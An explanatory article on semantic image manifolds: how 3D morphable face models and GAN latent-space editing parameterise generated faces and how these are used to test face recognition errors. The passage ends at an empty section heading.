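# Semantic image manifolds: how generated faces are parameterised and used to test face recognition

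## What is a semantic image manifold?

A semantic image manifold is the set of all images that a generator can produce as its meaningful parameters vary over their allowed ranges. The generator can be any program or model that turns parameter values into an image, such as a graphics renderer or a neural network. For faces, the parameters include the turn of the head, the lighting, the expression and the proportions of the face.

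Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues (2021) gave the set this name in *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models*. They generated images with a simulator, which renders faces from an explicit 3D model, and searched those images for faces that face recognition software gets wrong. In the talk *Using Generative Models for Faces to Test Neural Networks*, Ruiz (2021) proposed also running such tests with generative adversarial networks, which are neural networks that learn to produce realistic images from examples.

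The motive was to help people who deploy face recognition know beforehand when and how it will fail. This can only partly be learned from a collection of existing photographs, because of how the software compares faces and what the standard collections contain.

### Face verification and its two errors

Face verification means deciding whether two images show the same person, as an automatic passport gate does when it compares a traveller with a passport photo. The software that does this, the face recogniser, first computes an embedding from each image. An embedding is a vector, often of several hundred numbers, and training shapes the recogniser so that images of one person give similar vectors and images of different people give dissimilar ones. The recogniser then measures how similar the two vectors u and v are. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between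 them:

s(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. The pair counts as a match if s reaches a decision threshold. For one network that Ruiz and colleagues trained, the threshold was 0.298, so two pictures with a similarity of 0.5 would match and two with 0.25 would not. Similarity scores and thresholds mean little outside the network they belong to. Three other networks in the same experiments had thresholds between 0.237 and 0.294.

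According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the system's owner sets the threshold to implement a policy. The threshold affects how often the system makes two kinds of error. A false match occurs when it accepts images of two different people as the same person, and a false non-match occurs when it rejects two images of the same person. Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common. Either error rate is therefore of little use without the other. Evaluators usually fix the false match rate at a very low value and report the resulting false non-match rate.

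The errors also have different causes. According to *FRTE Demographics*, a page from NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, false matches come mainly from anatomical similarity between two people and occur even in pristine images, while false non-matches depend strongly on image quality. Its examples are a camera that under-exposes a dark-skinned face or over-exposes a fair one, and a camera that captures a very tall or very short person's face at an odd pitch because nobody has adjusted it. Lighting and pitch are nuisance parameters, meaning that they change the image but not the person. A generator can vary them while holding the face constant, so it is well suited to studying false non-matches. Ruiz and colleagues accordingly tested their networks on pairs of images of one simulated person.

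### What fixed test sets leave out

Labeled Faces in the Wild, or LFW, has been the standard test of face verification for most of the past two decades. Huang, Ramesh and colleagues described the collection in *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (2007). It holds 13,233 images of 5,749 people, gathered from news articles on the web. *FaceNet* (2015), a paper on face embeddings, called it the de facto academic test set. Under the usual protocol, an experimenter divides 6,000 pairs of images, half of them showing the same person twice, into ten parts. The experimenter picks the threshold that works best on nine parts, measures accuracy on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been used for testing.

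Scores on this test are now close to the maximum. In *Goldilocks Test Sets for Face Verification*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024) tested 15 recognisers, trained with five methods on each of three datasets. Their average accuracy was 99.79%, or about 13 mistakes in 6,000 pairs. The *Labeled Faces in the Wild* homepage acknowledges that at least six pairs labelled "same person" show two different people, so even a perfect recogniser would score below 100%. The test's 3,000 pairs of different people are also too few to establish whether a system makes one false match in 100,000, and error rates that low matter in use.

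A near-perfect score gives little reassurance, because the photographs were never meant to cover the conditions in which people use the software. Huang and colleagues chose pictures that other people had taken for other purposes, so they could not control lighting or pose. They noted at the time that few of the images show extreme or very low lighting. They also kept only faces that an automatic face detector found, which left few views from the side, above or below. The homepage now carries a warning that poor lighting and extreme pose are not a major part of the collection, and that its makers did not publish it to vet commercial algorithms before deployment.

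The missing conditions could be photographed, but Ruiz and colleagues point out that a collection with carefully controlled lighting would be expensive and slow to make and might still not cover the full range. Wu and colleagues assembled a test set called Eclipse from police mugshots, which are taken under controlled conditions. Each same-person pair combines a dark exposure with a bright one, while the pairs of different people have similar exposures. The 15 recognisers that had averaged 99.79% on LFW averaged 82.81% on Eclipse. Every recogniser scored above 99.7% on randomly chosen pairs from the same source, so the drop was not caused by using mugshots. Wu and colleagues used a recogniser to pick out the hardest candidate pairs, so Eclipse shows that strong recognisers fail on clean photographs with unequal exposure, but not how often they would do so at a border or a bank.

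NIST's continuing evaluation comes closer to that. Developers submit algorithms, and NIST runs them on large sets of photographs from visa applications, arrests and border crossings. The figures below are false non-match rates from NIST's results as of 19 October 2026, as summarised in *FRTE 1:1 Verification* by Neurotechnology, a developer that takes part in the evaluation. The median covers all developers with a result in that row.

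| Images compared | False match rate held at | Best developer | Median developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot and mugshot | 0.001% | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 0.0001% | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa photo and border photo, heads turned at least 45° apart | 0.0001% | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Border photo and border photo | 0.0001% | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo and kiosk photo | 0.001% | 3.34% | 13.17% |

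The second and third rows are the easiest to compare, because they use the same two collections and the same false match rate and differ only in the angle of the head. The median error grows fivefold between them, while the best algorithm's error less than doubles. A large turn of the head is therefore now manageable for the leading algorithms but still a serious problem for the typical product. Kiosks, which take the picture with no operator present, remain difficult for nearly all algorithms, even though the false match rate in that row is ten times higher than at the border. The best algorithm's exact lead on kiosk images is uncertain. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026), an account of NIST's release of 1 September, reports an error of 0.53% for one algorithm on these images and between 3.7% and 4% for its nearest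 rivals. It gives the best result for pairs of visa photos, the most controlled images of all, as 0.06%.

Capture conditions still matter, but we can't tell from the photographs which condition caused the errors. According to Neurotechnology, many kiosk images show the face at a steep downward pitch, some cut off part of the face, and some have other people in the background. No one can retake one of those photographs with only the pitch corrected, but someone using an image generator can change the pitch alone by adjusting one number.

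### The manifold as a set of images

Write the generator as a function g. It takes a list of parameter values θ and returns an image g(θ). If Θ is the set of all the values that the experimenter allows, the semantic image manifold is

M = { g(θ) : θ ∈ Θ }.

M depends on the allowed parameter ranges as much as on the program. Limiting head turns to 30° gives a smaller manifold than allowing turns of up to 90° with the same renderer, and a recogniser that passes every test on the smaller manifold could fail on the larger one.

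In mathematics, a manifold is a set that looks like flat space of some fixed dimension when viewed close up. The Earth's surface, for example, sits in three-dimensional space, but latitude and longitude are enough to locate a point on it. Similarly, θ locates an image among all possible images. Researchers who test face recognition use the word loosely and do not usually check the formal conditions.

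A colour image of 112 by 112 pixels, a common input size for face recognisers, has three brightness values per pixel, or 37,632 numbers in all. With 256 levels for each value, the number of possible images has more than 90,000 digits, and nearly all of those images look like random noise. The largest search that Ruiz and colleagues ran varied only 62 parameters. Thirty controlled the shape of the face and thirty its colouring, both through a 3D morphable model, which is a statistical model of faces learned from 3D scans. The other two set the head's yaw (its turn to the left or right) and pitch (its tilt up or down). The resulting manifold has at most 62 dimensions inside a space of 37,632. It is still far too large to check exhaustively, since trying ten values for each parameter would give 10⁶² combinations.

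The manifold is "semantic" because its parameters have meanings that a person can understand. Ruiz and colleagues use the idea of hidden variables to contrast this with photography. A real photograph depends on some factors that the experimenter can name, such as the camera angle, and on others that nobody has identified. The experimenter can control the named factors only with difficulty and the others not at all. In a simulator every factor is known and adjustable, so when a recogniser fails on a simulated pair, the experimenter can describe the failure by the settings that produced the pair.

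### Pixel noise and the manifold hypothesis

Most research on fooling image recognition has instead changed pixels directly. An adversarial example, in the sense that Christian Szegedy, Ian Goodfellow and others made familiar in the mid-2010s, is an ordinary image x with a small change δ added to its pixels. The attacker computes δ so that x + δ looks the same to a person but makes the model give a wrong answer. Typically, no pixel value may change by more than a small amount ε, so the allowed images form a tiny box around x that extends in all 37,632 dimensions of the image space.

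The semantic manifold, by contrast, has few dimensions but extends a long way, because turning a head from frontal to profile changes a large share of the pixels by a large amount. Ruiz and colleagues contrast their manifold with the "adversarial image manifold" of the earlier literature, and say that they are looking for plausible scenes that might be rare but still mislead the model. Someone has to compute targeted noise and insert it, whereas a turned head in poor light can make a recogniser fail with no attacker present. Such failures therefore interest people who test systems for everyday use.

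One advantage of testing with pixel noise is that when the change is too small to see, the picture still shows the same person, so the correct answer is known. Large movements along a semantic manifold do not guarantee this, because a control labelled "age" or "expression" might also alter the features by which people recognise someone. A recogniser that then reports two different people might be correct.

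The term is also easy to confuse with the manifold hypothesis, the broader idea in machine learning that real high-dimensional data, such as photographs of faces, lie on or near sets of far lower dimension. That hypothesis is an empirical claim, and people cite it to explain why neural networks can learn from images. A semantic image manifold is defined by specifying g and Θ, so it exists whether or not the hypothesis is true, and it need not coincide with the set of real face photographs.

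Each set can contain images that the other lacks. Some generated images resemble nothing that a camera would record, and Ruiz and colleagues concede that even the best simulators available to them left a substantial domain gap, a statistical difference between generated and real images. There are also real photographs that the generator cannot reproduce. Their simulator has controls for shape, colouring, expression, pose, lighting and the camera, but none of these can add a full beard. The 15 recognisers averaged 92.62% on a second test set from Wu and colleagues, in which each same-person pair shows a man once clean-shaven and once fully bearded. Testing every setting of the simulator would not reveal this weakness with beards.

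### What exploring the manifold involves

The simplest way to explore the manifold is a sweep, in which the tester changes one parameter in steps and holds the others fixed. Ruiz and colleagues kept a simulated face's shape, colouring and expression constant and rendered it from the front, then at a series of angles from one profile to the other. They plotted the cosine similarity between the frontal image and each turned one. Where the curve dips, the recogniser is less able to match the two images to the same person.

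A sweep misses failures that occur only when several settings combine, such as a particular jaw seen from a particular angle. Random sampling can catch these failures because the tester draws all the parameters together from some distribution and counts the errors. The error rate depends on that distribution, so wider ranges or more extreme faces would change it. When Ruiz and colleagues drew 1,000 settings uniformly from their 62-parameter space, one of their networks failed once.

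Sampling found only one failure in 1,000 draws, which is little to learn from. Adversarial testing instead uses the outcomes of earlier trials to choose the next settings. Against the same network in the same space, it found a failure in 51 of 100 runs. The two results are compatible because sampling estimates how common failures are under a chosen distribution, while adversarial testing searches for failures, even those confined to a small part of the manifold.

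## How does a 3D face model turn pose, lighting and expression into an image?

When the generator is a simulator, the function g that turns parameters into an image is an explicit series of calculations. Some parameters set the shape and colour of a 3D surface. Others set how that surface is positioned in front of a virtual camera and how it is lit. A renderer then calculates the colour of each pixel.

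The surface comes from a 3D morphable model. *A Morphable Model for the Synthesis of 3D Faces* (Blanz and Vetter, 1999) introduced the method, which turns a set of example faces into vectors and mixes them to make new faces. *3D Morphable Face Models* (Egger, Smith and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the twenty years that followed, describes two ideas behind it. One is to store a face's shape and colour separately from the lighting and the camera. The other is to put all the faces into point-to-point correspondence, so that the point marking the tip of the nose in one face marks it in every face.

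Eigenfaces, an older method, mixed photographs pixel by pixel, without correspondence between points on the faces. Blending two people whose eyes are differently spaced would produce a picture with four faint eyes, because features fade in and out instead of moving. Mixing the positions of matching points gives the blended face two eyes at an intermediate spacing.

### A face as two weighted sums

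Blanz and Vetter (2003), in *Face Recognition Based on Fitting a 3D Morphable Model*, built their model from laser scans of 100 men and 100 women. They described each face with the same mesh of 75,972 points, or vertices, joined into small triangles. Listing the three coordinates of every vertex gives a vector of 227,916 numbers for the face's shape. A second vector of the same length holds the red, green and blue values at the vertices.

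Principal component analysis then reduces these vectors to a manageable number of controls. It subtracts the average face from every scan and finds the direction along which the remaining differences vary most. Next it finds the direction at right angles to the first that has the greatest remaining variance, and so on. Two hundred scans yield at most 199 directions, because their differences from the average add up to zero. Each direction, or component, is a pattern of displacement for all the vertices at once. A new face is the mean face plus a weighted sum of these patterns, and its colour is a second sum of the same kind:

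shape = s̄ + Σ aᵢ σᵢ uᵢ

colour = c̄ + Σ bᵢ τᵢ vᵢ

Here s̄ is the mean shape, uᵢ is the i-th shape component, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of the scanned faces along that component. The symbols c̄, vᵢ and τᵢ are the corresponding quantities for colour. The experimenter sets the coefficients aᵢ and bᵢ.

Multiplying by σᵢ puts all the controls on one scale. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022), a study of how people judge differences between faces, uses this form and draws each coefficient from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On any one component, about 68% of such faces lie between −1 and +1, and about 95% between −2 and +2. Each coefficient therefore measures, in standard deviations, how unusual a face is among the scans. A step of 1 moves the vertices farther on the first component than on the hundredth.

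A component also has no simple name. Egger and colleagues note that the analysis works without labels, so its components do not match the attributes people use to describe a face. One component might widen the jaw, lengthen the nose and lower the brow together. The word "semantic" therefore fits the yaw angle better than it fits the third shape coefficient.

Search ranges should also take account of all the coefficients together, because a face can be extreme overall even when no single coefficient is. If d independent coefficients each have a variance of 1, the expected sum of their squares is d, so a typical face lies about √d from the mean. With 199 coefficients, that distance is about 14. A face with every coefficient at +2 would lie about 28 from the mean, twice the usual distance. The mean face, at distance 0, is also far from typical. Moving a face steadily outward from the mean along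 one line makes it more distinctive and eventually a caricature. Ruiz and colleagues used a cautious range in their yaw sweep, making 25 identities by varying the first shape and first colour components within one standard deviation of the mean.

### Expression, and two models in use

Most models treat an expression as a displacement added to the neutral face. The modellers scan people with a neutral face and again while they smile or frown, subtract the first shape from the second, and run principal component analysis on the differences. The shape formula gains a third term:

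shape = s̄ + Σ aᵢ σᵢ uᵢ + Σ eₖ ρₖ wₖ

The eₖ are expression coefficients, the wₖ are expression components and the ρₖ are their standard deviations. This separates identity from expression, but a given set of expression coefficients adds the same displacement to every face, so a given smile moves the corners of a broad mouth as far as those of a narrow one. Usually no single coefficient controls smiling, because the expression components, like the shape components, have no built-in meaning.

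Gerig, Morel-Forster and colleagues built the 2017 Basel Face Model this way (*Morphable Face Models*, 2017). Its neutral scans come from 100 men and 100 women, with more people over 40 than in the 2009 version. Its expression scans cover anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The faces were scanned under even lighting. Any shadow in a scan would become part of the skin colour and reappear under every simulated light.

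*Learning a model of facial shape and expression from 4D scans* (Li, Bolkart and colleagues, 2017) introduced FLAME, a model that covers the whole head and neck and has moving joints.

| | Basel Face Model 2017 | FLAME |
|---|---|---|
| Scans for shape | 200 neutral faces | 3,800 heads |
| Scans for expression | 160 | 21,000 frames of 3D recordings |
| Shape components | 199 | 300 |
| Expression components | 100 | 100 |
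| Colour components | 199 | none in the 2017 release |
| Joints | none | neck, jaw and both eyeballs |

FLAME starts from a template head of 5,023 vertices and adds displacements for shape, expression and pose. It then rotates the vertices around the joints, whose positions depend on the head's shape. The mouth opens when the jaw rotates, as in a real head. Rotation alone would look wrong where the skin stretches, so the pose displacements draw out the cheeks as the mouth opens and reshape the neck as the head turns. Li and colleagues learned these corrections from about 8,000 further scans.

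Li and colleagues compared FLAME with the 2009 Basel model by fitting both to neutral scans of 100 people who were not in the training data. FLAME with 198 shape components came within half a millimetre of 94% of the scanned points, against 92% for the Basel model with all its components. With 300 components, FLAME reached 96%. This small lead is in geometry only. The Basel fits looked more realistic because they contained finer detail, but that detail came from the people in the training scans and was absent from the faces being fitted.

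Ruiz and colleagues combined the two models, taking shape, expression and joints from FLAME and skin colour from the Basel model. FLAME is still in use, and in November 2025 Li and colleagues released a version under an open licence. Earlier versions were licensed only for non-commercial research.

### Pose and camera

The next step places the surface in front of the camera. A rotation by three angles (yaw, pitch and roll) and a shift in three directions move each vertex from its position in the head to a position (X, Y, Z) relative to the camera, where Z is the distance along the line of sight. A perspective camera then maps the vertex to the image point

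x = f X / Z,  y = f Y / Z,

measured from the centre of the picture, where f is the focal length.

Dividing by the depth Z makes nearer parts of the face look larger. If the tip of the nose is 10 cm closer to the camera than the ears, the camera magnifies it about 5% more than the ears when the ears are 2 m away, and 25% more when they are 50 cm away. Camera distance therefore changes the apparent proportions of a face while its 3D shape stays the same. Some simulators use a simpler camera that ignores this effect. Egger and colleagues report that at selfie distance, the simpler camera misplaces facial landmarks by about 6% of the distance between the eyes.

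### Lighting

The brightness of a skin point depends on its albedo, which is the share of incoming light that it reflects, and on its normal, the direction in which the surface faces at that point. The simplest useful model has an ambient light, which reaches every point equally, and one distant lamp. For a matte surface the brightness is

I = ρ (A + D cos φ),

where ρ is the albedo, A and D are the strengths of the ambient light and the lamp, and φ is the angle between the normal and the direction of the lamp. If φ exceeds 90°, the surface faces away from the lamp and the second term is zero. A colour image needs this calculation once each for red, green and blue. Blanz and Vetter added a third term for shine, which peaks where the skin reflects the lamp towards the camera like a mirror.

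Take a point in the middle of the forehead with albedo 0.6, under ambient light of 0.5 and a lamp of strength 0.4 that stands exactly to one side. When the head turns 40° towards the lamp, the angle φ is 50°. Since cos 50° equals sin 40°, the brightness is

0.6 × (0.5 + 0.4 × sin 40°) ≈ 0.45.

When the head turns back to face the camera, the normal is at right angles to the lamp's light, so the lamp contributes nothing and the brightness falls to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

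If the lamp is moved next to the camera, the forehead has a brightness of 0.54 when the head faces forwards and 0.48 after the same 40° turn, so the turn that brightened the skin now darkens it. With the lamp off, the brightness is 0.30 throughout. Pose and lighting interact, meaning that the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. A yaw sweep under a single light therefore tests turned heads only under that light.

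Real surroundings have many sources of light, including windows, walls and sky. Spherical harmonics describe them all with a few numbers. They are standard patterns of variation over the sphere of possible directions, and they add up to a lighting environment much as sine waves add up to a sound. The first pattern is constant. The next three vary smoothly from one side of the sphere to the other, and the five after those vary more quickly. The brightness of a point becomes

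I = ρ Σ ℓₖ Bₖ(n), for k = 1 to 9,

where n is the normal, Bₖ(n) is the value of the k-th pattern in that direction and ℓₖ is the coefficient that the experimenter sets. The constant pattern plays the part of the ambient light in the example, and the next three can brighten one side of the head as the lamp did. Nine patterns suffice because a matte surface gathers light from a whole hemisphere, which blurs any fine detail in the surroundings. Egger and colleagues put the share of the reflectance function's energy that they capture at 98%. Separate coefficients for red, green and blue bring the total to 27, so the light can be warm on one side and bluish on the other.

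The formula leaves out cast shadows because it contains the point's normal but not its position. It assigns the same light to a point beside the nose and a point on the forehead if they face the same way, even if the nose blocks the lamp from one of them. To find such shadows, a renderer must check whether anything blocks the light from each point. Blanz and Vetter did this by processing the scene a second time from the lamp's direction. Any point hidden in that view is in shadow.

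This simplification can make a test too easy. In *Empirically Analyzing the Effect of Dataset Biases on Deep Face Recognition Systems* (2017), Kortylewski, Egger and colleagues trained two neural networks to tell 30 simulated people apart. The training faces all looked straight ahead and were lit only from directions between one side and the front. Both networks also recognised the faces well when the light came from the other side. Kortylewski and colleagues suggest this might be because there were no hard shadows, so the networks could rely on edges that barely changed with the lighting. Good results under this kind of lighting are therefore weak evidence that a recogniser can handle a face in harsh sun.

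### From triangles to pixels

By this stage every vertex has a position in the picture and a colour. For each pixel, the renderer finds the triangles that cover it and keeps the one nearest to the camera, so the nose on a turned face can hide part of the far cheek. It then blends the colours of that triangle's three corners. Some simulators then adjust contrast and colour balance, as a camera would. Pixels that no triangle covers show the background, which is a randomly chosen texture in Kortylewski and colleagues' generator.

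### Which parameters define the person

In *Training Deep Face Recognition Systems with Synthetic Data* (2018), Kortylewski, Schneider and colleagues assume that 3D shape and colour fully determine a person's identity. Their generator uses the 2017 Basel model and defines each person with 398 numbers, 199 for shape and 199 for colour. The nuisance parameters are 100 expression coefficients, six numbers for pose, 27 for lighting, and the choice of background.

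The ranges and distributions of the nuisance parameters need to be chosen as carefully as those of the shape parameters. Kortylewski and colleagues sampled yaw evenly from −90° to 90°, pitch from −30° to 30° and roll from −15° to 15°. Sampling the 27 lighting coefficients evenly could have produced lighting that never occurs in reality, so they drew them from a distribution estimated from 14,348 real photographs.

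Equating identity with shape and colour is convenient for tests on same-person pairs, because two renderings with identical shape and colour coefficients show the same 3D face by construction. The assumption is less safe for pairs meant to show different people, because the formulas include no threshold at which one person becomes another. Changing one shape coefficient by 0.01 formally creates a new identity, even though nobody could tell the two faces apart. Shape can also change while the person stays the same. In 1999, for example, Blanz and Vetter showed a reconstructed face gaining and losing weight.

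*Can Synthetic Faces Undo the Damage of Dataset Bias To Face Recognition* (Kortylewski, Egger and colleagues, 2018) names full control over separate parameters as the advantage of morphable models over generative adversarial networks. Users can set each parameter separately, but the forehead example shows that the parameters' effects on the image are not independent.

### Fitting a model to photographs

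The pipeline can also run in reverse to find the parameters that reproduce a given photograph. Blanz and Vetter had a user click on six to eight points, such as the corners of the eyes. Their program started from the average face and repeatedly rendered it, compared the result with the photograph and adjusted the parameters. It minimised a sum of three main parts: the squared differences in pixel colour, the squared distances between the clicked points and the matching vertices, and a penalty that grows with the squares of the shape and colour coefficients. The penalty keeps the program from fitting a blurred or shaded patch with an improbable face. Each fit took four and a half minutes on a computer of the time.

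Blanz and Vetter used the recovered coefficients to identify people across large changes of pose. They compared the coefficients from different photographs and picked the right person in 95.0% of trials on one collection and 95.9% on another. But two photographs of the same person did not give identical coefficients, partly because dark skin in strong light can look the same as lighter skin in weak light.

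DECA, a program released in December 2020, reconstructs FLAME faces from photographs. Ruiz and colleagues used it to extract shape, colour and expression coefficients from the faces in CASIA WebFace, a training collection of about 491,000 photographs. However, the faces they rendered for their tests do not copy any existing person.

### What the models leave out

Neither model includes hair, glasses or headwear. The Basel scans deliberately excluded make-up, beards and hair in the facial area, and FLAME covers the full head but without hair. Most morphable models also lack the inside of the mouth.

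Fine skin detail is missing for a different reason. Li and colleagues explain that a model that depends on correspondence across people represents wrinkles and pores poorly, because those on one face have no matching points on another. Some researchers now pass renderings through a neural network that adds realism.

The choice of people scanned also limits the models. Blanz and Vetter used scans of 200 people, one of them Asian and the rest white. In 2019, Egger and colleagues still found a strong bias towards white faces in every available model, including the largest.

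*Can Synthetic Faces Undo the Damage of Dataset Bias To Face Recognition*, by Kortylewski and colleagues, gives an idea of how much these gaps matter. It compares a recogniser trained only on rendered faces with one trained on real photographs, testing both on real photographs. On Multi-PIE, a laboratory collection whose controlled light and background resemble the simulator's conditions, the recogniser trained on renderings scored 88.9% and the other 91.2%. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, whose photographs contain ordinary clutter, the scores were 80.1% and 94.1%. In their other 2018 paper, Kortylewski and colleagues attribute a similar difference in performance to missing skin detail, facial hair and objects in front of the face, and to the narrow range of people scanned. They did not correct these one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

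## How do learned image generators gain the same controls?

A generator trained on photographs learns to reproduce whatever they contain, including teeth, wrinkles, backgrounds, and the hair, glasses and pores that rendered faces lack, so nobody has to model these details. However, the photographs don't come with the settings that produced them, so the generator has no named settings. Its input is a latent code, a vector of numbers with no given meanings.

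Researchers have looked for controls inside finished generators, built them in before training, and used a rendered 3D face to guide the image.

### Realistic faces without named controls

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns a random latent code into an image, and the discriminator estimates how likely each image, real or generated, is to be real. Training makes the discriminator better at telling real images from generated ones and the generator better at producing images that pass as real. Nothing in this procedure makes one entry of the latent code control age and another control pose.

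StyleGAN, which makes faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, has two latent spaces, called Z space and W space. Its input is z, a vector in Z space made of 512 random numbers that follow a normal distribution. A small mapping network converts z into w, a vector in W space that feeds all 18 layers of the network that draws the image. Vectors in W space need not follow a normal distribution, so W space can fit the variety of the training faces more closely.

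A diffusion model works differently. During training, a program mixes a photograph x₀ with random noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) ε,

where aₜ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the step number t rises. The network learns to estimate ε from xₜ. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes some of the estimated noise at each step. Many versions do this to a compressed form of the image instead of its pixels.

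The network can also take a condition, such as a written prompt. A prompt can ask for a head turned to the left, but it is a poor way to specify an exact angle such as 40°. It can also change features it doesn't mention. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Face-MakeUpV2* that asking for glasses or red lipstick often distorts other parts of the face or shifts the person's identity.

### Finding directions in a finished GAN

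In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) looked for controls in already-trained GANs. Their method, InterFaceGAN, assumes that a flat boundary in latent space separates faces with an attribute, such as glasses, from faces without it.

They generated 500,000 faces from random codes and scored each one with a classifier that had learned smile, age, gender and glasses from labelled photographs of celebrities. The classifier also located five points on each face, which showed whether the head was turned left or right. For each attribute, they kept only the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces, because the classifier is unreliable on ambiguous faces, such as middle-aged ones. They then fitted a linear support vector machine, which finds a flat boundary between two groups of points, to the codes for 70% of these faces.

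Let n be the vector of length 1 at right angles to the boundary. To edit a face, the user moves its code along n:

w′ = w + αn.

A positive α adds the attribute and a negative α removes it. If the attribute's score is λ times the distance from the boundary, the edit changes the score by λα. The edit doesn't change the generator.

On PGGAN, an older GAN with only a Z space, the boundaries correctly sorted more than 95% of the held-out faces with high or low scores. On the other 480,000 faces, accuracy ranged from 75.3% for age to 90.3% for pose. A flat boundary therefore works well for clear cases and less well for the rest, although some of the apparent mistakes may be errors by the classifier.

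The user sets a direction n and a step size α, which has no natural unit. Moving along n turns the head smoothly, but because the pose boundary came from a left-or-right label, α = 1 does not correspond to any particular number of degrees. The network determines the rest of the image. PGGAN produced profile views and many faces with glasses, although its training photographs contained few of either. Its profiles are therefore based on few real examples, which is a drawback in a test of extreme poses.

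Large steps can also make an edited face look like a different person. Shen and colleagues found that this happened once a code was more than about 5 units from the boundary in Z space. A random code's distance from the boundary follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so fewer than one code in a million lies that far away.

### Entanglement

Directions for different attributes can overlap, so that changing one attribute also changes another. This is called entanglement, and one way to measure it is n₁ · n₂, the cosine of the angle between two directions. In PGGAN the cosine was 0.49 for age and gender, 0.38 for age and glasses, and 0.52 for gender and glasses. For the same three pairs, the attribute scores of the generated faces had similar correlations of 0.42, 0.35 and 0.47. Pose and smile were nearly at right angles to all the other directions. Shen and colleagues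 trace the overlap to the training photographs, in which older men are more likely to wear glasses.

To change age without adding glasses, they subtract the shared part:

n₁′ = n₁ − (n₁ · n₂) n₂.

With n₁ for age and n₂ for glasses, the new direction is n₁ − 0.38 n₂. Its dot product with n₂ is 0.38 − 0.38 = 0, so moving along it keeps the code at the same distance from the glasses boundary. A step of α now moves the code only 0.86α further from the age boundary, rather than α, because 1 − 0.38² ≈ 0.86.

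This correction fails in StyleGAN's W space. In *InterFaceGAN*, a longer study of the same method, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) edited 2,000 faces and ran the classifier again on the results. Moving faces along the age direction in W space raised the age score by 0.54 and the glasses score by 0.20, and changed the other scores by at most 0.03. The age and glasses directions were already almost at right angles, so there was almost nothing to subtract. The earlier paper attributes the link to StyleGAN having learned an age direction that already included glasses. A tester therefore has to check the edited images as well as the angles between directions.

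Entanglement can also be asymmetric. In PGGAN, making a face older barely changed its glasses score, but adding glasses raised its age score a lot. Part of that rise might come from the classifier, if it had learned to associate glasses with age.

Shen and colleagues also used a face recogniser to compare each face before and after editing. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means less similar, edits in W space scored 0.46 for pose, 0.40 for gender, 0.37 for glasses, 0.28 for age and 0.21 for smile. Unlike a simulator, the generator may change the face itself when it turns the head, so the pose score could reflect that change, the recogniser's difficulty with turned heads, or both.

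The method is still in use. Kirchner, Gudi and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation*, applied it to a diffusion autoencoder, which encodes a photograph as one vector for general attributes and another for fine detail, and decodes both back into an image. They sought directions for 12 facial action units, which are standard movements such as lowering the brow. Many of these movements occur together in real expressions, so when fitting the direction for one, they included the labels of others to keep their effects out of that direction. They also used projection to remove nuisance attributes such as glasses.

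The average correlation between facial movements, ignoring sign, was 0.16 in the real images and 0.09 in the generated ones. A software detector, rather than human annotators, identified the movements. Each generated face also had exactly one movement switched on, which would change the correlations even if the edits didn't separate the movements any better. So the drop is weak evidence that the method reduces entanglement.

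### Training a GAN on 3D face settings

Searching a trained GAN yields only the controls it happened to learn. *GIF* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) instead trained StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN, with the FLAME head model's controls as input. The user sets 236 numbers: 100 for shape, 50 for expression, 6 for the head and jaw, 50 for skin colour, 27 for lighting and 3 for the camera. A separate style vector of 512 numbers controls what FLAME does not model, including hair, clothing and background.

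The network's images matched the 236 numbers poorly when it received them as a plain list. It had to learn from examples how a 3D head projects onto a picture and which parts hide others, but a renderer can calculate both. GIF therefore renders the FLAME head twice, once with skin colour and lighting and once with colours that encode the direction each part of the surface faces. It inserts both renderings into the generator at several resolutions, so that each part of a rendering lines up with the part of the image it should influence. A training penalty also discourages changes in facial texture when only the shape, pose or expression settings change.

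The training set was about 65,500 Flickr photographs, and the face-fitting program DECA estimated the settings for each. To measure control, Ghosh and colleagues generated about 1,000 faces for each type of setting, ran DECA on them, and compared the requested 3D face with the one DECA recovered. The table gives the root-mean-square distance between matching points on the two faces, which is the square root of the average squared distance.

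| Setting varied | Plain list of numbers | Renderings (GIF) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 3.43 mm | 3.02 mm |
| Expression | 23.05 mm | 5.00 mm |
| Pose | 29.69 mm | 5.61 mm |

The renderings greatly improved control of expression and pose but made little difference to shape. In a test with people, participants saw a FLAME rendering between two generated images, one from each version, and chose GIF's image as the closer match 89.4% of the time.

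The distances combine the generator's errors with DECA's. Because DECA also labelled the training photographs, some errors could cancel out. Suppose DECA estimates a 50° head turn as 45°. Photographs of such heads are then labelled 45°, and the generator learns to draw a 50° turn when a user asks for 45°. DECA estimates the turn in the new image as 45°, so the measured error is zero. A tester who used this generator to find the angle where a recogniser starts to fail would get an answer 5° too low. The comparison by people does not depend on DECA's estimate for the generated image, but it shows only which of two images is closer to the request.

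DECA systematically confuses skin colour with lighting. Ghosh and colleagues report that its lighting settings captured most of the colour variation in the training data. GIF inherits this confusion, so changing the light could also change the apparent skin tone.

GIF also struggles with profiles, which often contain severe artefacts. The training photographs are centred on the eyes, with a roughly fixed distance between them. In a profile the eyes nearly line up, so keeping that distance would require an extreme close-up.

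### Giving a GAN a camera

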